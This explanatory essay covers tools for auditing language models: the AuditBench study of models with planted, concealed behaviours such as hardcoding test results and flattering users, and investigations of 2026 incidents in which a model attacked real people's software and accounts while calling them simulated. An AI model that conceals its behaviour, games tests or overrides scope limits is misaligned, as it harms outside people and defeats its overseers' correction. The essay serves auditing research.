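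In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to assess a dog-breed classifier in five conditions. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model had chosen and an attribution map. They failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted breeds. A viewer can see that a breed is wrong, but a map only shows which parts of the photograph the model used, and the viewer has to work out whether that is a problem.

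*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) argues that the tasks in some user studies don't reflect what real developers need. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a task closer to a developer's job. A concept bottleneck model detects concepts in an image and then bases its answer on them. In six sessions, computer science graduate students reviewed a model's concepts and marked those that shouldn't affect the answer. People can judge a concept more easily than a patch of highlighted pixels, but six sessions are far too few to measure how much this helps.

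### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran a more demanding exercise. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and then to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

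The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. This access seems to have helped, but the exercise can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because every team with one also had the other. Searching the data may also have been unusually productive, because some of the training documents described the flaws that the model would learn to exploit.

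People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so it is hard to compare tools this way. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with investigator agents, language models that examine another model by themselves. But they tested their agents on the same hidden objective, and a tool that works well for one behaviour may not work for others.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

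Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a large open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user or becoming drastically more cheerful as the chat goes on, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another responds to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

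They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess. The weaker of their two methods used rewritten replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

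The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every set-up it could chat with the model under investigation and give it standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 it also had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten possible behaviours, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted one. This is a lenient measure, much like a top-10 score for a software localization tool. Each model and set-up was run 16 times, for a total of 11,648 runs.

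| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| three unusual prompting methods, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| transcripts from Petri, a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| having it write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
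| having it continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work by prompting the model, without examining its internals. They use the same unusual prompting methods as the second row, but a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the replies at once. Tool output didn't count toward the 25,000-token limit, so the agent also got a lot of extra evidence to read. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more evidence rather than from better prompts.

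The best tool was also well suited to half of the models. These had learned about their behaviour from documents, and they tended to reveal it when asked to continue a document. The success rate on these models was 86.6% after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the other models, which had learned from conversations.

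### What looking inside the model added

Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the learned features that were active as the model answered general questions.
- The logit lens showed which words the model was leaning towards partway through its layers.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret activations, described them in ordinary language.
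- Two steering tools added a direction to the activations, one intended to make the model more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess.

Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models under investigation:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| documents | weaker | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
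| conversations | weaker | changed by less than 1 point |
| documents | stronger | down by 3.5 points |
| conversations | stronger | down by 3.8 points |

Some tools helped more than the average gain in the first row suggests. Steering towards honesty lowered success on the models in that row by 11 points, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The activation oracle and steering towards confession did best. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

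But the gain may partly reflect how the tools were developed. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted them using 12 of the 56 models. Those 12 had all received the weaker training against confession, and six of them are among the 14 models in the first row. Success on the other eight would be a fairer test of whether reading activations helps with an unfamiliar model.

One of the six models had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two helper-based prompting tools. Tools that read the model's internals were therefore useful,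 but in this case good prompts revealed the behaviour at least as often.

No activation-based tool helped the agent discover that the model favoured Anthropic's researchers. When a helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

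The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed good evidence when tested alone but did not improve the performance of the agent that used them. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations based on what the agents did.

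Agents often failed to use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue plain text, they never did so. With a helper, this method reliably revealed some behaviours, but agents found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs when they had to write the prompts themselves. When agents could start the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. By contrast, programmers with ranked lists tended to open them, although many soon gave up.

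Misleading evidence can also distract an agent from something it would have found by itself. Agents that read Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, they used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without the transcripts almost never considered. Petri raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 on the four models that deferred to users who were wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on the four that withheld information to protect animals.

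Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent investigated those instead. A repair agent given the wrong list of suspicious files can still find the right file by following function calls, but a false report gives the auditing agent no similar links to the real fault.

Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcoded test results, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The feature was closely related to the planted behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was faking its solutions. For the model that grew more cheerful, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent misread it as sycophancy. Many students in Parnin and Orso's study likewise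 looked at the faulty line and kept searching.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap each explains. The helper-based tools are some evidence for underuse, since they do the prompting that agents neglected. These tools don't solve the problem of forming a hypothesis, which may explain why even the best tool failed in 42% of runs.

The size of the gap will also depend on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, and they expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. A more capable agent might recognise what the programming feature implied. It might also find more behaviours through chat alone, leaving less for the tools to add, as happened when repair agents could already find the right files.

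### How realistic the planted behaviours are

Developers know which behaviours they planted in a benchmark's models, so they can check an auditor's answers, but the way they plant those behaviours can make them unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of their models briefly on one behaviour. They cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. In their experiments, an agent that compared activations before and after training could infer the subject of the training data much better than one that only sent prompts.

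A behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave no such concentrated trace. In the earlier comparison of software faults, a tool's advantage on artificial faults often disappeared on real ones, and the same could happen with interpretability tools. Even among AuditBench's planted behaviours, the same tools helped on some models and did harm on others with the same behaviours, only because the models were trained differently.

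The answer key is also incomplete. Llama already had quirks before any were planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove them, so an agent that reported a real but unplanted problem would get no credit for it.

Planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural ones in at least one respect, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to hide them. Nobody knows which of the four training recipes produces behaviour most like the misbehaviour of future models. The researchers recommend testing tools on models from all four. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't choose an auditing tool by its average score.

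### What investigators used after real incidents

Investigations of two sets of incidents in 2026 show which tools researchers used to study real misbehaviour. Both sets involved Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model, during tests of its hacking ability.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It described its targets as "personas" created for the exercise.

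In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attack resulted from this mistake. They restarted the task just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

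With about four additions, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so a lack of information can't fully explain the behaviour. The result also shows a limit of auditing by chat, because an auditor who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would often have got the right answer.

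This method resembles delta debugging on a program's inputs more than activation patching. Järviniemi and colleagues changed what the model read, observed what it did, and studied its written reasoning. Their main analysis didn't trace the attack to components or training data. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. But they call their evidence indirect, since they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

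Anthropic had that information, and in September it published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which covers four cases. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had good reason to think so.

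The clearest evidence again came from experiments that varied what the model read. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised this in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run with a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction.

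Anthropic then looked for signs in the activations that Mythos 5 had doubted its own statements. One tool turned activations into written descriptions. Another measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. When Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which it referred to a simulation, the written descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

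Anthropic considers these results, by themselves, only "weakly suggestive" of hidden doubt. The tool's descriptions can be fabricated, and the 19% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same description when the model had no such doubts. For some of Mythos 5's later answers, the tool described the model as building a justification for continuing. But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the tool may simply have described that text.

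A similar analysis of a different, internal model had a better comparison. That model often said it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued anyway. In 10 of 210 such answers, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, but Anthropic found no reliable sign of this when the model chose to stop. The difference supports the interpretation, though 10 is a small number of answers.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers more than its interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with them. Yet this incident shows why researchers want evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that conclusion, which had relied on the models' statements. One of its automated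 monitors made a similar mistake, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

Anthropic also searched the training records for a cause, using language models to find episodes in which a model had argued its way around a rule. During reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards, Mythos 5 did this in 3.4% of episodes early in the stage and 2.0% late in it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. Most of these episodes came from a small group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution.

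The search found training episodes that resembled the misbehaviour, but it did not identify a single root cause. It also did not estimate what would happen if those episodes were removed, so it wasn't training-data attribution in the strict sense. The decline over training counts against the simplest explanation, that these episodes were teaching the model to reason this way.

A retraining experiment was more informative. Starting from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained another version with more tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries, including by accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in simulated tests from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the new version averaged 2.8.

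Anthropic had tried early versions of such tasks while training Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the misbehaviour. No list of suspicious training examples could have included this cause, because the tasks were missing from the training. Software fault localization tools have the same difficulty with bugs caused by missing code.

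Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of a real and a simulated internet. Until the incidents, Anthropic therefore had no failing run of this kind to investigate, with interpretability tools or any others.
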